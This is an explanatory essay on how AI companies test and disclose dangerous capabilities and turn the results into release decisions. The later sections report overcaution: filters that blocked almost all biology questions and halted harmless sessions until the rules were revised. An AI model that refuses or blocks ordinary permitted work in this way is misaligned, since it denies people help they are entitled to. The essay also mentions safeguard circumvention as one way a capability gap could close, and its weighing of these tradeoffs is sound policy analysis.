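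Readers can make both of the usual mistakes about a proof produced by an AI model. An amateur who reads about it may expect the app to solve a favourite problem right away, while a professional may decide that the proof was luck or publicity because the app gets a routine lemma wrong.

One recent result came from a model that the public could soon buy. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours during testing before their release in November. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, and rewriting it for a proof checker is a different achievement from finding a new one.

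The 30 hours are elapsed time, so the cost depends on how many copies of the model were working. At the list price of $40 per million output tokens, producing 10 million tokens would cost $400, and producing a billion would cost $40,000. An enthusiastic amateur could afford $400, but $40,000 would need a research grant. It also matters who runs the model, because Anthropic's engineers could choose how to divide up the work and notice when it had gone wrong, which a first-time user might not manage.

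Fable 5.2 went on general sale, so outsiders can try to repeat that work. They can't repeat a result from a model that is still internal, whatever they are willing to pay. They can check the proof, but they can't measure how often the model succeeds or how much help it needed.

### What companies disclose

The Future of Life Institute compared what eight companies had reported about elicitation for models available in late 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described at least some of their methods. The comparison lists "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Readers couldn't tell whether a low score from one of those five reflected the model's limits or inadequate testing, though the companies may have used good methods without describing them.

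The three that did report gave different details. Anthropic described flexible token limits, prompts revised after failures, scores that counted several attempts, and helpful-only versions. Google DeepMind gave the number of attempts in its cybersecurity tests, which ranged from 10 to 50. OpenAI reported using scaffolds, special prompts and extra training where relevant, but didn't specify which evaluations used which methods.

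*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored what companies promise in 12 safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they will handle catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%.

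That best-practice score was lowest for analysing and evaluating risk, at 39%, compared with 75% for governance. Companies could therefore learn much about good governance by copying each other, but even the best of them had written little about how to measure a risk and decide whether it was acceptable. No framework reached 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. Many used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps.

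These scores measure written promises, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its framework requires. Several frameworks have changed since they were scored. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments without explaining why. Anthropic's August risk report lists changes to the policy, which makes such changes easier to spot.

Anthropic's September system card is more informative than most of what the institute found in 2025. It includes the rubrics experts used, the scores Anthropic considers notable, and the reason for using a helpful-only version of the model. The review's uncertainty about the number of experts shows that basic facts can still be hard to find, even in a document of more than 200 pages.

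Comparing scores across companies is even harder. To build its index, Epoch AI had to read AISI's scores off charts and ask Irregular privately whether different companies' figures were comparable. It also had to combine tests that counted a single attempt with others that allowed 8, 12 or 16. Publishing a short table of the nine items above with every score would have saved much of that work.

### From a result to a release decision

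A company that knows the elicitation gap for a dangerous task still has to decide whether to withhold the weights, restrict access to selected users, add safeguards, or release the model and monitor its use. The right choice depends on what causes the gap, because some causes disappear much faster than others.

| Why ordinary users fall short | What could close the gap | What the company should do |
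|---|---|---|
| Safeguards stop them | A way around the safeguards, or publication of the weights | Withhold the weights and keep testing the safeguards |
| They lack a good scaffold | Somebody publishes one | Add safeguards now, since the gap could close in a day |
| They can't afford the tokens | Falling prices | Limit and monitor very large runs, and set a date to review the decision |
| They can't recognise a good answer | Better models, or a partner who knows the subject | Restrict specialised help to vetted users |
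| They lack equipment and hands-on skill | Practice, time and money | Monitor novices' use, and assess skilled groups separately |
| Nothing, because they already succeed | No gap remains | Delay the release or restrict access to the ability |

If even the strongest elicitation fails to produce the dangerous ability, monitoring may be enough for a hosted model. Publishing the weights is reasonable only if the testers also fine-tuned the model and the company has left a safety margin for better elicitation techniques developed later.

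Anthropic has used several of these measures for similar models. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, then split later models into Fable for the public and Mythos for vetted users. Fable 5.1 let all users look for flaws in source code but still blocked riskier cybersecurity work. Because the model had become more capable, Anthropic accepted that its filters would block some harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now also apply for access to advanced cybersecurity abilities on the cheaper Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

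A high score does not always settle whether a model has a dangerous ability. When Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign, the helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its danger thresholds for manipulation. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people. Only a study with real people could show whether the score corresponds to actual influence.

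### What caution costs

A company that bases its safeguards on the most a model can do may deny useful help to people who could never have misused it. When Fable 5 went on sale, Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions, and some users' sessions stopped in the middle of harmless work. Constantin reports that Anthropic revised its safeguards in August to allow everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and basic biology. Blocked requests fell by 85%. If people asked much the same questions before and after, the revised rules would have allowed about that share of the questions Anthropic had blocked.

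Anthropic justified the blocks by citing its tests, in which the model could give someone trying to make a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. A critic can accept these results and still object that the tests concerned a rare and determined user, while the blocks hindered millions of ordinary users for two months.

Anthropic replies that a filter can't easily separate legitimate researchers from people with bad intentions. Developing a live vaccine involves growing the organism it protects against, and a person with bad intentions can describe a request as ordinary research. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* adds that biological ability is harder to observe and measure than hacking ability. Security experts had watched models pass recognisable milestones for years before Mythos. Warning signs in biology may be less clear, and a pathogen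 spreads by itself, so SecureBio considers improvising a response afterwards far more dangerous in biology than in hacking.

The reply is a good reason to start with strict safeguards on a hosted model, where the company can loosen them later, but not to keep them strict. Elicitation tests can show that a model needs safeguards, but they don't measure how many harmless requests those safeguards block. A company has to measure that separately and should publish the result beside the danger score so that outsiders can judge the tradeoff.

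Binary thresholds make the trade-off harder. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a forum post, notes that Anthropic took protective measures against novel weapons with Mythos 5 even though it judged the model to be below the CB-2 threshold. It proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding warning levels between them, each tied to an obstacle that the model has removed. For instance, if a model could speed up reading the scientific literature but still gave bad practical advice, the company could restrict specialised research help without restricting students' questions.
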